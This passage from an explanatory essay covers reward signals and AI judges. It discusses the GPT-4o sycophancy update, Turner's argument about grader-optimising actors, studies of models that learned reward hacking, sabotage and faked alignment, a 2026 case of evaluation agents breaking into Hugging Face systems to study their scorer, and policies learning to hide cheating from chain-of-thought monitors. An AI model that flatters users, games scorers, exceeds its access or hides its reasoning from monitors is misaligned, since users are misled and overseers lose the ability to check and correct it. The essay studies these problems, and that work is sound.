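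Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mix, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved scores on the safety tests. Williams and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. This often helped, and it stopped the policy from lying about bookings, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

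No real users took part, and the researchers chose situations where they expected harmful answers to earn good ratings. The experiments show that this kind of training can teach a model to target the few users who reward harmful answers. They don't show how many real users would reward such answers, or whether a commercial system has learned to target them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, a related problem affected real users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the updated model as overly flattering or agreeable. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

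According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes to the use of memory and newer data. The results of OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it. It released the update because of the positive results from users.

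The cause is less certain. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, but its "early assessment" is that they may have caused the problem in combination. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the shift larger. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. In its first account, OpenAI had said more definitely that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so they don't establish how much of the problem came from the thumbs ratings.

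The release trial was a poor check on that signal. OpenAI's trials count thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, so the company tested the update partly on the kind of feedback it had trained on. If users reward agreeable answers, both the training signal and the trial will favour them. The expert testers were a more independent check, and OpenAI later said it should have paid closer attention to them.

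After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a release over problems with behaviour, including personality and deception, even when user trials look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before release, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

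OpenAI also said it was changing how it uses feedback, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should reduce answers that please people at first and disappoint them later. It would not detect a change in what users want, because the people reporting their satisfaction would already have spent months with the policy.

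## Policies that aim at the judge's approval

A policy can exploit a judge without representing it. Wang's policies, for instance, learned to write fluent wrong solutions because training reinforced such solutions when they scored well. A more capable policy might predict what the judge will approve and choose its outputs to match. Both kinds of policy earn high scores in training, but they behave differently when the judge changes.

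### Two policies with the same training record

Suppose two policies summarise long reports, and the judge checks every summary against the whole report. The first policy has learned to find the main results and state them accurately. The second estimates the score the judge would give each summary it could write, and writes the one with the highest estimate. An accurate summary scores 7. A summary with an invented, striking result scores 9 if the judge misses the invention and 2 if the judge catches it. During training the judge always catches it, so both policies write accurate summaries and a developer can't tell them apart by comparing their outputs.

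The developer then switches to a cheaper judge that reads only the first ten pages of each report. If the second policy thinks the judge will check the invented result with probability $p$, the expected score of inventing it is

$$2p+9(1-p)=9-7p$$

This is more than 7 when $p$ is below 2/7, or about 29%. Once the second policy finds out that the judge stops at page ten, it starts inventing results from later pages, with no further training. The first policy continues to write accurate summaries. Training against the new judge could teach it to invent results too, but only after it happened to invent some and scored well for them.

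A developer can therefore look for approval-seeking by changing what the policy believes about the judge and checking whether its outputs change. This test doesn't show whether the policy seeks approval for its own sake or only as a means to something else.

### The argument against approval-seeking designs

In 2022 Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued that developers should not try to build approval-seeking systems, even with a very good judge. Turner calls the policy the actor and the judge the grader. In his example, developers want an AI system to make diamonds. They build a grader that predicts how many diamonds a plan would produce, and they train an actor to want plans that the grader rates highly. The argument has three premises:

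1. The actor wants a high evaluation, and cares about diamonds only so far as they help it get one.
2. The grader overrates some plans. For example, a plan might be worded so that the grader predicts diamonds that will never exist.
3. A capable actor will look for such plans, because some of them score higher than any honest plan.

So the more successfully developers give the actor this motive, the harder it works to fool the grader. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident that this would hold even for a grader somewhat more intelligent than the actor.

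The argument holds even if the actor tampers with nothing. For example, the grade could be how highly Albert Einstein would rate the plan after thinking about it. The actor would then have no device to break into, but some plans would still mislead Einstein.

The main weakness of the first premise is that it may describe few real systems. Turner criticizes a design in which the actor is meant to be motivated by evaluations. Rewarding a policy for touching a diamond is different, because the reward changes the policy's weights and needn't become something the policy wants. If ordinary training on a score doesn't produce that motive, the argument doesn't apply to most RLHF.

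The second premise is hard to deny for a grader that must judge every possible plan. Turner concedes that it fails in easy cases, such as a grader that approves only a few plans fixed in advance, and that a small set of possible actions makes the problem manageable. Critics discussing his argument raised the stronger objection that a grader needn't judge a plan by its contents alone. If people could see why the actor expected a plan to score well, they could reject plans it had chosen for their effect on the grader, even if they couldn't predict what those plans would do. This defence works only if people can inspect the actor's actual reasoning.

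One objection to the third premise is that real systems don't search through all possible plans. If one plan in a million fools the grader, an actor that draws three plans at random and picks the best will almost never find such a plan. Turner agrees that someone who thinks of a few plans and picks the most promising is not a grader-optimiser, his term for an actor whose main aim is a high evaluation. But one critic pointed out that a short list of plans is only as safe as the process that produced it. An actor that aims for approval and can identify the grader's weaknesses can put a misleading plan at the top of a list of three.

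Critics also questioned whether Turner's alternative, training a system to care about diamonds directly, is any better, since training could instil the wrong values just as it could produce a faulty grader. Turner replies that if developers fully succeed in making a system value diamonds, it makes diamonds, whereas if they fully succeed in making it value high evaluations, it will still exploit any error the grader makes. I find this convincing as a point about what each design aims for, but it doesn't show which aim is easier to reach, which was mostly what the critics were questioning.

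### Does training on a score produce a score-seeker?

Earlier in 2022, *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) had argued against the assumption that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. The essay defines a *reward optimiser* as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. It covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which calculate the update from the score outside the policy. This calculation doesn't require the policy to represent the score.

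In the essay's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, which are mostly about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that the button causes its rewards. But if training has never reinforced thoughts about the button, the robot has no particular reason to want to press it. It may even have a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about something other than rubbish.

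According to the essay, the fact that training selects for high reward does not show that it selects for wanting reward, because the same reasoning would apply to any aim that leads to high reward. If a robot gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet most of what people want is something else.

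Several replies narrow the claim. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in 2024, reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. They disagree partly about which algorithms the claim covers. A system does aim at reward if it predicts the future reward from each plan and chooses the plan with the most. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that don't plan in this way.

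The most important reply for language models is that they learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins. The robot has no thoughts about reward when training starts, but a language model has been pretrained on text about rewards, graders and benchmarks. It can already produce the thought "the tests only check two inputs", and training can reinforce that thought if it leads to a high score. Turner wrote in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed pretrained language models. He has since dropped the argument that reward-seeking thoughts would appear too late to become central, and now considers reward optimisation more likely, though he still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

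Another reason for doubt, which the essay itself raises, is that when a policy trains on many kinds of task, each task reinforces its own skills, but thinking about how the work will be scored can increase reward on all of them. The essay replies that such training also reinforces doing the tasks. That reply is weaker when the tests are easy to cheat, because training then sometimes rewards cheating.

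Whether training a policy on a score makes it seek the score is an empirical question, not settled by definition, and the available evidence is hard to interpret. For example, reward hacking, such as writing the expected test results straight into a program, doesn't show that a policy is aiming at the score, because the policy can learn the behavior as a habit.

### Cheating and wider misbehaviour

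*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) examines what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on Anthropic coding tasks that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to cooperate with malicious requests, pretend to share its developers' aims, and sabotage code when it worked as a programming agent, although the training had rewarded none of these three behaviours.

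A simple goal of scoring highly doesn't explain this misbehaviour well, since much of it earned no score. In a further experiment, the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The two policies had earned reward in much the same way but learned different things, which supports Turner's view that a reward shapes a policy without determining its goals. The experiment doesn't show whether either policy had reward as a goal. The model also didn't discover the methods of cheating unaided.

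### Agents that studied their scorer

A 2026 case gives more direct evidence that policies reason about their judge. In July, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a research group that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

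The investigators had AI models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
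| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the labelling model had to assign each agent one main reason, it assigned "understanding the scorer" to about 60% and "finding solutions or records" to about 30%. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), that after finding the answers, the agents kept coordinating and turned their attention to the system that would score them.

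They did so because they had read a paper about the benchmark and believed from it that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the answers the agents already had would have earned full marks. The agents were therefore acting on a mistaken belief about the scorer. A habit of cheating that training had reinforced could explain why they took the answers, but it less easily explains why they then spent days trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist.

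This is good evidence that the agents represented a judge and planned around it, but much weaker evidence that they valued its approval for its own sake. An agent that only wanted to complete its assigned task might also treat a passing score as the sign of success. Turner's definition separates these motives by whether an agent would give up completing the task to get the score when it can't have both. Many of these agents never had that choice, because their tasks were accidentally impossible to solve as intended.

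Some of the behaviour is also evidence against explaining it as a simple desire for a high score. Agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments so that others could learn about the scorer. Several first reasoned that their own chance of passing was already close to zero, so they had less to lose, but others gave weight to helping their peers or keeping a promise. The policies may have had several motives, or may have treated the group's success as their own.

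The counts are rough. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. Most of their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts Sol's share at roughly 5% of the activity. Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* objected to relying on a model that had been involved, and pointed to a case where an AI analyst had described an agent's deceptive message too kindly. The investigators also could not query the main model involved, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, so their findings can't show that training on scores produced it.

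Almost all of the agents' attempts at deception targeted automated checks. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, although their methods could have missed some. Learning to mislead human raters is different, because a policy can do so without reasoning about them.

### Why developers hide reasoning from graders

The investigators could study the agents' motives only because the agents wrote down their reasoning in a *chain of thought*, a text that such models produce before an answer or action. Developers may want to let the judge read this text and lower the score when it contains a plan to cheat.

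Suppose a policy has a 30% chance of solving a programming task honestly, while cheating always passes the tests. Passing earns 1 point, and the judge subtracts 0.8 if the chain of thought mentions cheating.

| Behaviour | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Tries to solve the task honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 0.2 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 1.0 |

With the penalty, open cheating earns less reward than honest work, but hidden cheating earns the most. Training may first move the policy towards honest work, if honest attempts are more common in its samples, and then towards hidden cheating once it has sampled some.

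Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found this pattern in a reasoning model trained on coding tasks. A monitoring model that read the policy's chain of thought caught much more cheating than one that saw only its actions. When the team added the chain-of-thought monitor's verdicts to the reward, moderate training reduced cheating. With more training, the policy still cheated, but its chain of thought no longer revealed the intention to do so. They recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

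OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, according to Wijk and colleagues. The agents in the July evaluation worked hard to alter the record of their actions but made little effort to alter their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript would have seen it. The investigators suggest that the training policy may be one reason, since the agents may have learned that scorers don't look at the reasoning. They also suggest that the agents may have picked up this idea from the benchmark paper. They didn't test either explanation.

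Keeping reasoning out of the reward has drawbacks. The judge can't give credit for a sound method that ends in a mistake, or penalize a correct answer that the policy reached by cheating, unless the difference shows in the output. A developer who sees a plan to cheat in the chain of thought has to repair the test or change the task, which takes longer than adding a penalty. The chain of thought may also gradually become hard for people to read, because nothing in training rewards clarity.

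This drawback may be partly avoidable. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that the danger comes mainly from penalising visible cheating while still rewarding success on the task, and that a separate training stage rewarding only readable reasoning would avoid this conflict between incentives. The commenter had not tested this, and a policy could presumably learn to write readable but incomplete reasoning.

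Removing the chain of thought from the reward does not remove all the pressure on it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look innocent may also change the reasoning. Developers can also create an outer loop of the kind Krueger and colleagues studied. If they discard every training run in which they see the chain of thought mention cheating, they favour policies that cheat less, but also policies that cheat without mentioning it.

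This limits the defence that Turner's critics proposed, in which people inspect the actor's reasons instead of predicting the effects of its plans. Those reasons are most useful for catching an approval-seeking policy when the judge's approval doesn't depend on them. A developer can use them to decide whether to trust a policy, but the more often that decision feeds back into training, the less the developer can learn from the reasons.
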